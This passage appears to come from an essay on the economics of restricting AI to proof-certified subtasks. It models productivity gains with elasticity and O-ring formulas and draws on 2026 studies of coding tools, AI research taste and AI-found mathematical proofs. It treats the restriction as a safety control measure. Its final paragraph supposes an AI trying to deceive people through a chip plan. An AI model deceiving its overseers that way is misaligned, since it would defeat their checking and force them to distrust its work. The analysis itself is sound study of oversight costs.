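Let *s* be the share of a project's cost that goes on work the AI makes free. Suppose a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that every chip takes the same amount of block design and the same amount of integration. With $100 million, a company could develop one switch chip, spending $50 million on blocks and $50 million on everything else. Once blocks are free, $100 million pays for two chips. In general, a project costs 1 − s of what it used to, so the same budget produces

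*1/(1 − s)*

times as much.

The third premise holds fully in this calculation, because the rest of the work costs as much per chip as before. For the gain to stay under 10%, s would have to be below about 9%. By the rough estimate for chip design, certified subtasks could make up 12% to 49% of the cost, so the same money would pay for 1.14 to 1.96 times as many designs. The extra designs would probably be worth less than the earlier ones, since a company develops its most promising chips first.

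The third premise could also be wrong in either direction. If the cost of the remaining work per project changes by a factor m, the gain becomes 1/(m(1 − s)). With s at 0.5, cutting that cost by 20% raises the gain from 2 to 2.5. Increasing it by 50%, perhaps because engineers have more parts to fit together, lowers the gain to 1.33, and doubling it eliminates the gain.

Time doesn't always follow cost. Free blocks bring the launch forward only if block design was the bottleneck.

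### When plentiful parts can replace scarce work

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A block with generous timing margins takes more design work but is easier to fit into the chip. If blocks took no effort to design, a team could ask for wide margins everywhere and do less integration work.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily a project can replace one kind of work with another. This σ is unrelated to the standard deviation in the option model. If block work becomes 1% cheaper relative to integration, the ratio of block work to integration rises by about σ%. At σ = 0 the ratio is fixed.

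Suppose σ is constant and below 1. Let p₁ be the price of the certifiable work and p₂ the price of the rest, with constants a₁ and a₂ for how much the project depends on each. The cost c of one project then satisfies

*c^(1−σ) = a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ)*

The certifiable work's share of the cost, s, is the first term on the right divided by the total. When the AI brings p₁ down to zero, that term vanishes and leaves (1 − s)c^(1−σ). A project therefore costs c(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)), and a fixed budget produces

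*1/(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))*

times as much. At σ = 0 this is the earlier formula. As σ approaches 1 the gain grows without limit, because free work can then stand in for nearly all the rest.

The formula assumes that the people and money freed from block work move to the remaining work. They may not be able to, since someone good at designing circuits may be bad at judging what customers want. If nobody moves, the project gets no more of the remaining work done than before, and the gain is only 1/(1 − s)^(σ/(1−σ)).

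| Share of cost made free (s) | Resources move, σ = 0 | Resources move, σ = 0.5 | Resources stay, σ = 0 | Resources stay, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

With fixed proportions and no movement of resources, free blocks lead to no extra chips, though the company saves what it used to pay for them. A company that can hire and retrain over several years is closer to the columns where resources move, while an industry short of experienced architects is closer to the columns where they don't. The figure of 25 is probably too high, because it assumes that σ stays the same however cheap the blocks become. At some point, a wider margin stops making integration easier.

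### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this kind of model to the American economy. They call tasks "weak links" when a shortage of any one of them limits total output, which happens whenever σ is below 1. Their main estimate of σ is 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this decline if computers became plentiful but couldn't replace the things that stayed scarce.

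Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example similar to Bob's argument in the Arbital dialogue. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". In a talk of the same name, Jones estimates that an infinite supply of software would make Americans "just 2% richer", because software is about 2% of GDP.

That figure comes from the formula for resources that stay where they are, with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.3, the gain is under 1%. If the people who now write software moved to other work and were as productive there, the gain would be about 3% or 4%, depending on σ. Movement makes a bigger difference when a larger share of the economy is automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with σ at 0.3, automating a third of the economy with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18% if resources stayed where they were, but by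 nearly 80% if they moved freely. Much of the case for a small gain therefore depends on people staying in their old jobs, which is more plausible for a few years than for a few decades.

The 2% also doesn't apply to a single project. Software is a small share of GDP but a large share of what a software company spends, and it made up over 40% of even the IBS chip budget. The industries that use the AI could therefore gain a lot even if the national gain is small.

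Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth gives a better reason to worry about the restriction. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they did, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines for a fixed list of tasks soon stopped helping much, and most of the growth came from automating more tasks. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they describe as "heroic", and because the figure falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

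If the pattern holds, the value of a certified-subtasks-only AI would depend on whether people keep finding ways to specify more of their work. With fixed proportions and free movement, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the gain from 2 to 2.5, while raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the gain from 5 to 10, so the last pieces of a project that people learn to specify add far more value than the early ones.

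### Why the remaining work becomes more valuable

In some kinds of work, doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When machines take over some of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others.

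Suppose a chip would be worth $100 million if all ten engineering tasks were done perfectly, but people do each one at 90% quality. The chip is then worth 0.9¹⁰ of that, or $35 million. If certified AI does five of the tasks perfectly, the value rises to $59 million. People then have twice as much time for each remaining task. If that raises their quality to 95%, the chip is worth $77 million, and nearly half of the total improvement comes from the five tasks people still do.

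The AI also makes the human work worth more. Without the AI, perfecting one of the five human tasks would add $3.9 million. Once the AI does the other five tasks perfectly, but before anyone uses the extra time, perfecting that same task adds $6.6 million. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes because it increases the value of the bottleneck tasks they still do.

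The company's split of design costs before the AI arrived predicts how much it gains. Once the blocks are free, its whole design payroll goes to architects and integrators whether the gain was large or small, so that payroll is not evidence that the AI hardly mattered.

### Reorganising around cheap parts

These formulas assume a fixed list of tasks and estimate the effect of making some of them free. Critics reply that firms reorganise around whatever becomes cheap. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) expect the larger effects of AI to come from such reorganisation and describe one way it could happen. A data scientist might find some data, analyse it and draft a report. If AI does all three steps in a row, a person has to check only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking, so a firm may give AI a step even if a person would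 do it better.

Certified subtasks are well suited to chains, since a program can do the checking. An AI could turn a specification into circuit code, the code into gates and the gates into a layout without anyone looking at the stages in between. But under the restriction, any step that needs human judgement breaks the chain. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found signs that such breaks matter. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where the steps were scattered through the workflow used AI for fewer of them. (A language model worked out the order of the steps, so the evidence is rough.)

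A team could make its judgement calls at the start. For a chip, it would settle the features, speed and size, then give the AI everything else as one large certified subtask. That would suit a product like the xv6 kernel, but a team that learns what it wants by looking at early versions would have to keep rewriting the specification.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects more radically to Jones and Tonetti. He or she argues that growth is slow in their model because the weak links are human labour, and that the elasticity stops mattering once AI and robots can do that labour too. The blogger expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Even if that forecast is right, defenders of the restricted AI can't rely on it, because the restriction keeps subtask selection in human hands however capable the AI becomes.

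### Human checking as the scarce input

An unrestricted AI may also face a limit. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that when AI can do almost anything cheaply, the scarce input is people's capacity to check its work. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. As the gap between these costs widens, AI can do more and more work that is too expensive to check.

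They point out that AI products first caught on where people could judge the output in seconds, as with chat and images. For longer and riskier tasks, they expect companies to use unchecked work anyway, because it is profitable until something goes wrong. They don't think AI checkers solve this, because AIs share blind spots. All of this is theory, and they don't measure how much of today's AI output goes unchecked.

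On this account, a certificate reduces the human attention needed for checking, just as AI reduces the attention needed for the work itself, because a computer can run the proof checker. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to understand their final theorem but did not have to read its proof. Restricting AI to certified subtasks therefore moves scarce human attention from outputs to specifications. This saves attention whenever the specification is much shorter than the work it governs, as it is for the switch chip's lookup block. For a feature that customers will either like or ignore, writing the specification may take about as much effort as judging the result.

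### What happened when code became cheap

Software developers can already get parts of a program with very little effort. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

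| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it, close to Jones and Tonetti's figure for the whole economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that new apps became more common on four app marketplaces from mid-2025. But judging by ratings and downloads, people didn't spend more time on new apps as a group. A growing share of the new apps found almost no audience.

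This is good evidence for the third premise in one industry. Code became abundant, but the work of turning it into finished products did not shrink proportionally. It is only indirect evidence about certified parts, though, because the code came without proofs. Other people had to review it, and review is one of the human steps that Demirer, Musolff and Yang blame for the lost gains. A proof would replace much of that review, so certified code might have preserved more of the gains.

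But other differences suggest that an AI limited to certified subtasks would add less than these tools did. The developers could ask their tools for anything, including advice on what to build, while the limited AI would have refused requests outside those subtasks. Someone would also have had to write a formal specification for each piece of code, which few of these developers do. Even with perfect code, the developers would still have had to find users for their new apps.

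The 30% is also an early result, because many developers had used autonomous agents for only a short time. A firm that reorganised around the agents might do better. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it can't directly measure whether releases got better or worse.

### Old questions with checkable answers

Cost shares leave out some benefits because they include only work that people already pay for. Before 2026, for example, nobody could buy a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A single answer of that kind could in principle be worth more than all the savings on ordinary parts.

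In October 2026 AI systems settled a central question in theoretical computer science. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that even the best algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so for large enough problems it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, whatever c is. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and the result has a proof in Lean.

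The refutation matters a great deal to theorists, who had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, but it doesn't give engineers a better SAT solver. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in any computer's memory. The specification required only an algorithm that beats brute force on large enough inputs, and the AI systems supplied one. To get a useful solver, a chip company would have had to specify a speed on problems of a realistic size.

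In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the result Alice hoped for in the Arbital dialogue. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody has a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof satisfies mathematicians who mainly wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, but gives much less to those who hoped it would teach them something about prime numbers.

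The 3-SAT result fits the restriction better than the Riemann hypothesis proof does. A Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm by itself, and a gate could have released the algorithm and its proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Under the restriction, Claude could have submitted the finished proof, or proofs of lemmas that Alpöge requested, but it could not have suggested ideas. Claude might have succeeded without the guidance, but this case can't show that.

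People had posed both questions long before, Impagliazzo and Paturi in 1999 and Bernhard Riemann in 1859, and mathematicians had worked out why the answers would matter. So people had already selected the subtasks when the AI systems began, which is Bob's point about the theorems at MIRI. But his "useless" seems too strong for mathematics, where a restricted AI could work through many well-known open questions before anyone needed to think of new ones. Engineering has fewer such questions, because most of its specifications belong to a particular product and go out of date with it.

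### What an unrestricted AI would add

Restricting AI to certified subtasks means losing whatever it could contribute to uncertified work. The size of that loss depends on how good AI is at such work, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, typically reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since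 December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

That is rapid progress on work that has no certificate, since nobody can prove beforehand that an experiment is worth running. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems and written a program to score the answers. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, an earlier Claude model fell from slightly more efficient than the experts to about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in them or in the human submissions.

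An AI limited to certified subtasks could use much of this skill. People could ask for a result that beats a given score on a hidden test, and the AI could choose its own experiments inside the box if it had the computing power to run them. A high score is weaker evidence than a proof, but for such problems the main loss from the restriction would be the AI's explanations of what it had learned.

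AI seems weaker at deciding which problems deserve the effort. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts rather than whether a model picked the proposal that would have turned out better, so it may underrate a model with unusual but sound judgement.

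Results on ordinary office work are similar. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own research and publishing, such as graphic design and planning projects, and grades them by the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above October's best score.

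The factor m from the start can be used to estimate how much output the restriction gives up. A certified-subtasks-only AI leaves m at about 1. Suppose an unrestricted AI lowers the cost of the remaining work, including the cost of checking what the AI did, to m times its old level. With fixed proportions, it then produces 1/m times as much as the restricted AI, whatever s is. If it cuts that cost by a fifth, m is 0.8 and the restriction forgoes a further gain of 25%. If it cuts the cost by nine-tenths, m is 0.1 and the restriction forgoes a tenfold gain. A company whose restricted AI had already doubled its output might accept the smaller loss for the sake of safety, but it would find the larger one much harder to accept, especially if a less careful competitor used an unrestricted AI.

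However, checking could keep m high. The tests above used models that people broadly expected to attempt the task, and a grader who finds a weak report can mark it down. If people have good reason to think an AI is trying to deceive them, they might have to examine its plan for a chip so thoroughly that drawing up their own would take less work. Then m would be above 1, and people would lose nothing from the restriction because they would ignore the AI's plans anyway.
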